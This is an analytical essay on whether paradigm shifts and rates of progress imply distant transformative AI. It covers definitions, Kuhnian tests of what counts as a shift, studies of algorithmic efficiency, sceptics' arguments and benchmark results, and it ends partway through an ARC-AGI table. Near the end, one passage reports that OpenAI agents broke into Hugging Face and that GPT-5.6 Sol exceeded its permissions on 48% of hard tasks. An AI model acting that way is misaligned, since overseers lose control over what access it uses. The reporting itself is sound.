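# Paradigm shifts and rates of progress as evidence about near-term transformative AI

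## Transformative AI, paradigm shifts and rates of progress

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Estimates of its arrival differ by decades. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* notes that the heads of the leading AI companies speak of reaching AI that matches people in nearly every cognitive domain within years. Many others expect a much longer wait, often because of the record of past research. They argue that progress has been slow, that AI has had no recent paradigm shift (a change in a field's basic approach, as opposed to improvement within the existing one), or that AI needs a further shift whose timing nobody can predict. Some add that science as a whole is slowing down. Evaluating these arguments first requires specifying what kind of AI they claim is far off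 and how far off they claim it is.

### Transformative AI and AGI

The term goes back to a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that precipitates a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that left a lot to judgment, he added a longer definition, which any one of the following would satisfy:

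- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016
- a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition

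The second item describes an ability, while the short definition describes an effect. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter.

Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk, which is usually something far smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes caused by the Black Death and both world wars. Forecasters often translate a transformation of this size into economic growth. A common version is a tenfold acceleration, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario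 Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration would mean about 30%, enough to double the economy in under three years.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) also applies the word "transformative" to smaller changes, and proposes three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would change most of life, as electricity did. Only the top level, "radically transformative" AI, matches the industrial revolution, which is Karnofsky's standard. Someone who predicts that AI will be as big as electricity is therefore not predicting transformative AI in his sense, even if they call it transformative.

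Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. The term describes a system's capabilities, regardless of their effects on the world. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. People who use the term have never agreed on the threshold. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and states that its score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion.

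Transformative AI and AGI could each arrive without the other. Karnofsky's example of transformative AI without AGI is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technological progress enormously, but lacks many other human abilities. Conversely, a company could have AGI in its data centre with little effect on the economy for years, because the system costs too much to run, regulators restrict it, or firms take a long time to reorganise around it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society begins to change measurably. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has already claimed AGI, as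 TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* reports. Even if he is right, the world economy is not doubling every three years.

A forecast date for advanced AI means little without the question that produced it, because similar questions can produce very different dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from autumn 2023. Some were asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their pooled answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2116. The two questions are nearly identical in content, and both asked about feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the 69-year gap.

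The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. Yet experts on the same panel gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will match or exceed that of agriculture. A conditional median and an average are not strictly comparable, but the figures suggest that a fair number of these experts expect AI to have that impact before it reaches AGI.

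### Terms for measuring progress

Today's leading AI systems are large language models. These programs have billions of parameters, which are internal numbers that developers adjust until the programs predict text well. *Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Algorithmic progress* is any improvement that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. *Effective compute* multiplies the gains from both. If a lab uses four times as much compute as before, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, the lab's effective compute has grown by a factor of twelve.

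A *scaling law* is a fitted relation between a model's error and its compute, data and size. In a typical form the error falls by a constant fraction each time compute grows tenfold. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05,

error = k × (compute)^−0.05,

so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and the next factor of ten cuts what remains by another 11%. The error in question is usually error at predicting text. How many jobs a model with a given error could do is a separate matter, on which the formula is silent.

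Researchers measure AI progress with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend keeping the test items private, because a system that met the answers in training may score well without having the ability being tested. They also recommend having people do the same tasks under the same conditions. A benchmark becomes less informative once the best systems approach full marks, because their scores can barely rise however much they improve. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release.

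A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. These models use a lot of compute to produce each answer, so training compute alone understates the total compute behind their results.

The *rate of progress* is change per year on a stated measure, and it is meaningless unless the measure is given. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models that are now old on ten cognitive abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, a gain of roughly twelve points a year. GPT-5 reached the maximum score in mathematics, so the test could not register any further gains there. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them, so the rate of progress on that ability was zero. Sceptics and enthusiasts could therefore both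 cite accurate figures from the same results.

### Three arguments for a distant date

Argument A concerns the kind of progress AI still needs.

- A1. Language models will not become transformative AI, however far developers scale and refine them. A new paradigm has to come first.
- A2. Paradigm shifts are rare, and nobody can schedule one.
- Conclusion: transformative AI is far off.

The blogger Scott Alexander sets out a version of this argument, about AGI, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He names the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as sceptics who think the field went wrong with language models. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize for AI benchmarks, is another such sceptic. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quotes an old remark of his that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI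 by five to ten years. Alexander grants A1 for the sake of argument and attacks the step from it to the conclusion, which is the least explicit part of the argument. Getting a date from "rare" requires converting it into a number of years, and the conclusion also depends on no suitable new approach already being under development somewhere.

Argument B concerns the amount of progress, whatever its kind.

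- B1. Progress towards transformative AI has been slow.
- B2. Much of the distance remains.
- B3. The future pace will be about the same as the past pace.
- Conclusion: transformative AI is far off.

People rarely state B3, but the conclusion needs it. One forecasting model, which the research institute Epoch AI described in a review of forecasts up to 2022, did make it explicit. The modellers listed discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM (a neural-network design of the 1990s), fitted a straight line to their accumulation since 1945, and combined it with a guess at what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers had already made. The result was an 8% chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 and a median date beyond the year 3000. Epoch's staff gave the model little weight, 0.03 out of 1 among five models. They noted that the straight line could be wrong in either direction,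 because researchers may have made the easy discoveries first, or growing investment may speed up the rest. Karnofsky had raised the second possibility in 2016, when he worried that researchers who extrapolate offhand from past progress forget how much more money and interest the field now has.

Argument C starts outside AI altogether.

- C1. Science as a whole is slowing: discoveries of a given importance take more people and money than they used to.
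- C2. AI research is subject to the same slowdown.
- C3. Transformative AI would be among the most radical technologies in history, so it needs advances of the sort that have become scarce.
- Conclusion: transformative AI is unlikely soon.

C1 could be true while C2 is false, since an average over all of science can include fields that are speeding up. Even if both are true, they concern only the yield per researcher or per dollar, so a field's total output can still grow. For example, if the yield per researcher halves while the number of researchers quadruples, the field produces twice as much.

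Evidence against one of these arguments may not count against another. If benchmark scores rise quickly, that undermines B1 but not necessarily A1, because someone who thinks language models are a dead end can accept that the gains are real and still think they won't lead to transformative AI.

### What an observation can show

Each argument points to something people have observed, such as a gap since the last paradigm shift or a disappointing trend. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that it is likelier if that hypothesis is true than if a rival is. The ratio of the two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*, and the rule for using it is short:

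odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

If someone thinks "far" and "near" are equally probable, their odds are 1 to 1. Observing something twice as likely under "far" as under "near" changes the odds to 2 to 1. The probability of "far" rises from 50% to 67%, which still leaves a one-in-three chance of "near".

Many observations that fit "far" well have a ratio much closer to 1. Suppose two years pass without a new paradigm. If that had an 80% chance under "far" and a 60% chance under "near" (invented figures), the ratio is 1.33 and the probability of "far" rises only from 50% to 57%. Combining observations also risks counting the same fact twice. Three independent observations with a ratio of 2 each would multiply to 8 and raise an even prior to 89%. But "no recent shift", "slow progress" and "fewer big discoveries" may partly describe the same quiet period, in which case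 the combined ratio is well below 8.

"Far" and "near" also need dates. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive within decades is a much weaker claim than a forecast of three years, and much harder to refute. If transformative AI had a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance would be 14% within three years and 72% within twenty-five. If a good sceptical argument cut the yearly chance to 2%, those figures would fall to 6% and 40%. That would come close to defeating a confident three-year forecast, but would still leave a substantial chance of arrival within twenty-five years. Karnofsky's claim in 2016 was weaker still, a chance of at least 10% within twenty years. To overturn it, a sceptic has to show that transformative AI is very unlikely throughout that period. Chollet's remark, taken at face value, falls far short of showing that, because a setback of five to ten years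 is serious for a three-year forecast but only a modest correction to a twenty-five-year one.

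## What counts as a paradigm shift in AI

The premises of Argument A are that AI needs a new paradigm and that new paradigms are rare. To judge either premise, we have to decide which past events count as paradigm shifts, and people who write about AI use very different standards. The last shift came around 2010 by one standard and in 2024 by another.

### Kuhn's account and the looser use in AI

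The idea of a paradigm shift goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a 1962 book by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that in periods of normal science, researchers work within a shared paradigm, which supplies both their puzzles and the tools for solving them. Some puzzles resist solution and start to worry researchers, and these are called anomalies. If researchers lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with its anomalies, the field enters a crisis, and if a rival then replaces the paradigm, the field has gone through a revolution. A familiar example is the replacement of Earth-centred by Sun-centred astronomy. Kuhn also claimed that science done under different paradigms is "incommensurable", which means roughly that the two sides share no neutral standard for comparing their results.

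In AI, "paradigm shift" usually means a new way of building systems that works much better than the old one. One example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Before 2017, the leading design for language was the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and compresses what it has read into an internal state of fixed size. A transformer can look back at all the earlier words directly. Researchers switched without a crisis, simply because the transformer gave better results. The two designs are also commensurable, since anyone can train both on the same text and compare their errors.

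Kuhn's anomalies have a counterpart in AI. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a 2022 reply to Scott Alexander, Marcus pointed to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests with 442 authors, where scores improved on only some tasks as models grew. He called the abilities that were not improving the "wall", and he took the failures of large models as evidence (not proof, he insisted) that researchers should seriously consider alternatives. This reasoning follows Kuhn's, though developers have long since replaced the models Marcus discussed.

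Kuhn first described paradigm shifts as interruptions of long stable periods. Late in his career, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, he moved to an evolutionary account of science. AI researchers similarly disagree about whether their field advances through a few large breaks or a steady accumulation of small changes.

### Three tests

One way to define a shift is by exclusion. In 2022 Miceli-Barone, then a postdoctoral researcher at Edinburgh, asked the field for concrete predictions that could turn out false. Marcus asked him to define his terms, and Miceli-Barone replied with a short description of the current regime. A paradigm shift is then anything that falls outside the description. Marcus's own question later in the essay, whether AI can get all the way with "scaling and CNNs + RNNs + Transformers alone", gives a workable list of what the regime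 contained. (CNNs are networks designed mainly for images. RNNs are networks that read a sequence step by step, and the LSTM is one of them.)

The exclusion test can be applied without knowing what the next paradigm will be, but its results depend on when someone draws up the list. A list from 2022 contains both the LSTM and the transformer, so the move from one to the other counts as a change within the regime, and the last shift was the arrival of deep learning itself. A list from 2016 would not have included the transformer, so its author would have had to call the transformer a shift a year later.

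The boundary is also unclear. Marcus's example of a clear shift was a system in which a language model is only one component, alongside a memory of symbolic propositions that the system can read and rewrite. One of his readers asked whether *Memorizing Transformers*, a paper from that March which attached an external memory to a transformer, already qualified.

The ancestry test comes from Alexander's 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He lists the landmark discoveries on the way to modern language models:

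- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: multi-layer perceptrons (networks with layers between input and output)
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer and the large language model
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, and chatbots
- 2024: chain of thought, or computing for longer before answering

Alexander treats the list as an evolutionary tree. Any two chatbots share a recent common ancestor, while a chatbot and another descendant of the multi-layer perceptron may share only a very distant one. Alexander measures the size of the shift needed for AGI by how recent an ancestor it will share with today's language models. On Alexander's reading, LeCun thinks the first AGI may belong to deep learning but not to the language-model branch, so the common ancestor would date from before 2017. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else.

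Unlike the exclusion test, the tree gives shifts a size, but it sets no threshold for how big a fork must be to count as a paradigm shift. It also handles hybrids badly, as Marcus pointed out in 2022 when Alexander offered him a bet about the "descendants" of current models. If the first AGI were half language model and half something like Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense facts, supporters of both approaches could claim it as a descendant.

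The scaling test counts an improvement as a paradigm shift only if measurements show that it changes how fast performance improves as compute grows. Such improvements help small models only a little but large models a great deal. Improvements that save the same fraction of compute at every model size do not count. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this difference for the main changes in language models between 2012 and 2023. They were explaining efficiency gains rather than defining paradigm shifts, but their results can be used to apply the test.

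The table applies the tests to five developments, two of which still need explaining. In instruction tuning with human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones those people preferred. This turned text predictors into chatbots. The Chinchilla rebalancing, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Under the 2020 rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on about 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla formula, the model would be about 2.8 times larger and trained on about 3.5 times as much text.

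| Development | Exclusion test (2022 list) | Ancestry test | Scaling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, about 2010 | Yes, it began the regime on the list | Yes, an old and deep fork | Not measured, since the LSTM baseline already belongs to it |
| Transformer, 2017 | No, the list includes it and the design it replaced | Yes | Yes, errors fall faster with compute |
| Instruction tuning with human feedback, 2022 | No, unless "scaling alone" rules out extra training stages | Yes, a recent fork | No for text prediction, not measured for tasks |
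| Chinchilla rebalancing, 2022 | No, it is a way of scaling | Not on the list | Yes, the gain grows with compute |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | No, with the same proviso | Yes, the latest fork | Unsettled |
| **Date of the last shift** | **About 2010** | **2024, or earlier if only deep forks count** | **2022** |

The entry for reasoning models could change. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to expect that their training becomes more valuable with scale. Developers reinforce a model's successful attempts, so a model too weak to succeed occasionally has nothing to learn from. Several papers also report that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Forethought still finds no conclusive evidence, partly because there is no agreed way to measure how well the training carries over to unfamiliar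 tasks. If the effect were established, the last shift would date to 2024 under the scaling test too.

The Chinchilla row shows how far the scaling test departs from Kuhn. Researchers working on transformers found and fixed a mistake in how the models were trained, without inventing a new kind of system. Kuhn would surely have called this normal science.

A1 and A2 have to use the same test for a paradigm shift. Someone who thinks AI must leave deep learning behind needs an event on the scale of 2010, and those are rare. But anyone who would count an advance on the scale of reasoning models can't call shifts rare, because Alexander's list has two of about that size since 2022. Argument A fails if it claims that AI needs a small shift and then relies on the rarity of large ones. In 2022, Marcus and Alexander put the probability that AI needs a shift at 90% and 60%, but these estimates are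 comparable only if both men had the same kind of shift in mind.

### Where the gains in efficiency came from

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions were responsible.

Their unit is the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained by method A with compute C reaches a certain error, and a model trained by method B reaches the same error with less. The gain f is defined by

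compute needed with B = C / f(C).

If A needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and B needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3. Earlier work generally assumed that f was fixed for each invention. Gundlach and colleagues write f as a function of C, so the same invention can give a 3-fold gain in a small training run and a 300-fold gain in a large one.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove one improvement from a working system and measure how much worse it performs. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and compared the compute each version needed to reduce its prediction error to 5.3, a level all versions could reach. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Replacing an older method of adjusting the parameters with AdamW, the current standard, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. A better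 way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a new activation function by 1.17. Schedules for changing the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

Multiplying the measured effects of individual improvements exaggerates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four improvements at once to approximate the 2017 transformer, the loss predicted from the separate results was 3.55-fold, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. They compare undoing a single improvement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts aren't designed for it, so the swap overstates the modern engine's importance.

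Switching fully from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale. For changes the team did not test, published estimates give further gains of about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, 3-fold for better training text, and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into units. Multiplying all four gives a total of about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold is about 290 times larger.

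So the team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each:

error − 1.9 = k × (compute)^−α.

The 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 14% of an LSTM's avoidable error and about 19% of a modern transformer's. To match a modern transformer trained on compute C, an LSTM needs compute that grows as C to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM therefore grows as C^0.39, increasing about 2.4 times with each tenfold increase in C.

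The two transformers have nearly equal scaling exponents. Years of refinements somewhat reduced the compute needed to train the transformer but hardly changed how it scales.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023, and added up the gains since 2012:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the 2020 rule | 352-fold | 72% |
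| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. Two successive tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, so each should get half the credit, as it does with logarithms. By this measure, two changes produced 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The team suggests that training data, tokenisers, many small innovations they missed, or errors in the exponents could explain the difference.

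The total gain is very uncertain because the estimate extrapolates far beyond the scaling experiments. The biggest transformer in them had about 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and describes the first version of the paper, which went up to 10²³, as "heroically extrapolating". Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two big changes accounted for most of the gain throughout. It is therefore much safer to conclude that a few changes produced most of the gain than to rely on any particular figure for their contribution.

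The division of credit has two other weaknesses. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent and shrink the gap. And the Chinchilla figure is a calculation of how much the older rule would have wasted, assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct.

### A few large changes or many small ones

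People who see AI progress as gradual often point to how smoothly the efficiency curves rise. Gundlach and colleagues explain this smoothness differently. If an invention becomes more valuable as compute grows, and developers keep adding compute, measured efficiency keeps rising for years after the invention, even if nobody invents anything else. Forethought describes how an observer can then mistake one invention's growing advantage over an old method for a stream of new discoveries, by comparing each new model with that old method.

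Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same models show no growth when measured against ordinary transformers, assuming that the mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a constant factor of 2.

This weakens the inference that a smooth curve must come from many small steps. It also weakens the sceptics' inference that there has been no paradigm shift because no breakthrough is visible. At around 10¹⁵ FLOP, the entire change from LSTM to modern transformer gave less than a tenfold gain, with no sign that the gain would be hundreds of times greater in larger models. The next such invention could already exist in a paper that reports a modest improvement on a small model.

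One reply from defenders of gradual change is that the transformer itself developed gradually. Researchers had introduced attention, its central mechanism, for machine translation about three years earlier, and the 2017 design combined it with several other ideas, some of them already in use. "LSTM to transformer" is a single row in the table because Gundlach and colleagues compared the start and end of the process. This is a fair point about how researchers arrived at the transformer, but it does not change the finding that the finished design scales better.

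Another reply concerns the period studied. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) looked at 2019 to 2025, when the transformer was already standard. They combined model recipes and public collections of training text from those years, trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The text improved through wider collection and better filtering, and the recipes improved as changes to optimisers, normalisation and much else accumulated, so neither gain came from a single event.

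These results conflict less with Gundlach and colleagues' than they first appear to, since a study that begins in 2019 cannot detect a jump that happened in 2017. But they do suggest that the 88% figure gives too little weight to data. Gundlach and colleagues did not test training text or include it in their 3,360-fold total. Epoch AI thinks better data and scale-dependent inventions were both important, and notes that models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. However, Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can train on poor text without much harm. They also think better model recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, a benefit that measures of efficiency largely miss.

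The best evidence for the gradual view comes from improvements made after a model has learned to predict text. This stage, which Gundlach and colleagues exclude, includes instruction tuning and reasoning training. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual techniques of this sort usually help as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute, and that the first reasoning models gained roughly 10-fold on some mathematics and science tests. Several gains of that size within a few years look more like a series of medium-sized steps than one rare break.

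Some of those steps may be larger than they looked. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts designs with at most a twofold gain and count them among the improvements that do not depend on scale. Forethought cites two later papers, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Despite their different estimates, both papers find that the gain keeps growing with compute. That would make mixture-of-experts a paradigm shift under the scaling test too, although it is not on Alexander's list.

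## Whether transformative AI needs another paradigm shift

The first premise of Argument A is that language models will not become transformative AI, however far developers scale and refine them. Nobody can test this directly until transformative AI exists. But sceptics have made similar forecasts for years, often naming abilities that language models lacked, so we can check whether models have since gained them.

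### Early forecasts and the 2022 bets

Constantin (2017), in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, predicted that if human-level AI arrived within about a century, it would require a conceptual breakthrough, not just scaling and adjusting the deep learning of the day. Constantin counted neural networks and backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each parameter in a network, as major advances, and new network designs such as the LSTM as minor ones. By that standard the transformer was probably a minor advance too, so the success of language models since 2017 doesn't settle whether the prediction was right. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, suggested that the dominance of deep learning might be ending, but today's leading models are all deep-learning systems.

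In the 2022 exchange, Marcus gave a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift, and Alexander gave 60%. They disagreed more about whether AI would have to include symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to explicit symbols, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. Marcus gave this an 80% chance and Alexander 34%. If any return to symbols counts as a paradigm shift, their estimates imply that Marcus expected symbols in 89% of the cases where AI needs a shift, and Alexander in 57%.

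Alexander also proposed five bets. The first was about whether language models still had room to improve. Marcus basically agreed that they did, and they have improved a great deal since. Marcus considered the second and third too vague, because a hybrid of deep learning and something else might satisfy them. He accepted the fourth and fifth, which were about whether a paradigm shift is needed, but nobody can settle those until AGI exists.

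Finding that AGI doesn't need a paradigm shift would favor Alexander's forecast more strongly than the opposite finding would favor Marcus's. Alexander gave that outcome four times the probability Marcus did (40% against 10%), while Marcus gave the need for a shift only 1.5 times the probability Alexander did (90% against 60%).

Marcus made two other offers that remain open. He offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by 2029, but Musk never replied. He also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if "GPT-10", built just like GPT-3 but bigger, could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Developers are unlikely to test this, because they stopped relying on size alone. Today's models get extra stages of training that GPT-3 did not have, so one that passed the film test would still not meet his condition.

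### What sceptics think is missing

*A Bear Case*, an online essay from 2025, predicts that AI progress will continue but argues that no known way of improving AI is sufficient to reach AGI. This view is compatible with any number of rising benchmark scores, so to test it we need to know which abilities the present approach supposedly cannot produce.

One candidate is learning from few examples. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, illustrates the gap between AI and humans with AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice. AlphaStar played roughly 2,600 times as much, and the true gap is larger because professionals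 practise much less than this hypothetical person.

However, AlphaStar is an old system that was trained only on StarCraft, whereas a human player starts with years of general experience. Language models also start a new task with broad knowledge, which they get from far more text than anyone could read. Their training is still very inefficient by human standards, but we can't infer from that how many examples a trained model needs to learn something new, which matters more for many practical purposes.

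Another candidate is learning after deployment. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* reports a conjecture among top StarCraft players that AlphaStar's win rate eventually levelled off because its opponents learned how to beat it, while it could not learn from them. The top league is small, so the same people played it repeatedly. A language model's parameters also normally stay fixed after training. This is consistent with the scores of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 for long-term memory storage.

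Developers partly work around this by saving notes and summaries outside the model and feeding them back in. That addresses an objection from 2022. Marcus reported that Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford PhD student, put the probability that a paradigm shift was needed near 100% because GPT-3 lacked an external memory. But notes might work well for facts and badly for skills. Having a language model play the same opponents for a month, with its notes but without retraining, would test this better than a single match.

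Some sceptics think AI needs a better internal model of the world. Marcus called for systems that build and reason about long-term models of a changing world, and noted that LeCun agreed with him that scale alone would probably not be enough. The embodied AI chapter of a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that a system that only reads text or watches video tends to learn correlations. A robot can act, see what happens and revise its ideas about causes. Text also leaves out a lot of common sense because writers assume readers already have it.

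The same chapter says that learning about causes doesn't strictly require a body, and that there is no apparent intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level performance. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* is more pessimistic. It argues that models cannot learn from video as well as from text, and that this is an unsolved research problem that more data or compute won't fix.

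The last candidate is reliability. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the Nautilus essay that preceded the exchange with Alexander, Marcus described a system that labelled an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" to it. Systems of that period are weak evidence about current ones. Chollet's argument in *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook Deep Learning with Python, is harder to answer by pointing to better models. It discusses the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. Language models tended to give the standard answer even to altered versions where it made no sense. Developers fixed the examples that people had noticed, but small changes to the wording brought the failures back. Chollet estimates that over 25,000 people work full-time reviewing such failures and writing better answers.

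If Chollet is right, each new model will look more reliable on known failures without necessarily being more reliable on new ones, which makes developers' own figures hard to interpret. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, reports that its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0%. The drop could reflect a general improvement in judgment or a fix aimed at one famous failure.

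### The AAAI survey

AAAI's report also includes a survey of AI researchers. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The AAAI survey had 475 respondents. 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research, and about 20% were students. A little over half came from North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose embodied AI. The 76% therefore probably covers only those who chose the AGI questions, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to choose them.

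The question was about scaling, but press accounts described it differently. The headline in The Decoder refers to language models. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the question as being about whether neural networks alone would be enough. Someone might think that scaling GPT-4 would never produce AGI, but that a language model with one or two new training methods would. That person would answer "unlikely" and still reject A1, the claim that refining language models won't work either.

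Another question, closer to A1, was what share of the techniques would have to be symbolic for AI to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% answered at least half. Only 55% of the sample chose that topic, so roughly 160 people gave that answer. Their view deserves some weight, but they gave it by early 2025, before any of the models discussed next existed.

### ARC-AGI as a test of the premise

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, from the organisation that Chollet co-founded, are a useful test because their designers looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". The solver sees a few worked examples of a puzzle, infers the rule and applies it. ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal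 and how the game behaves, and then plan.

A player's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on whether they finish and how many actions they use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People can solve all the games, but many use more actions than the median or give up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

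| Model | Result reported | Standard harness | With more of its past reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | by July 2026 | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | July 2026 | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

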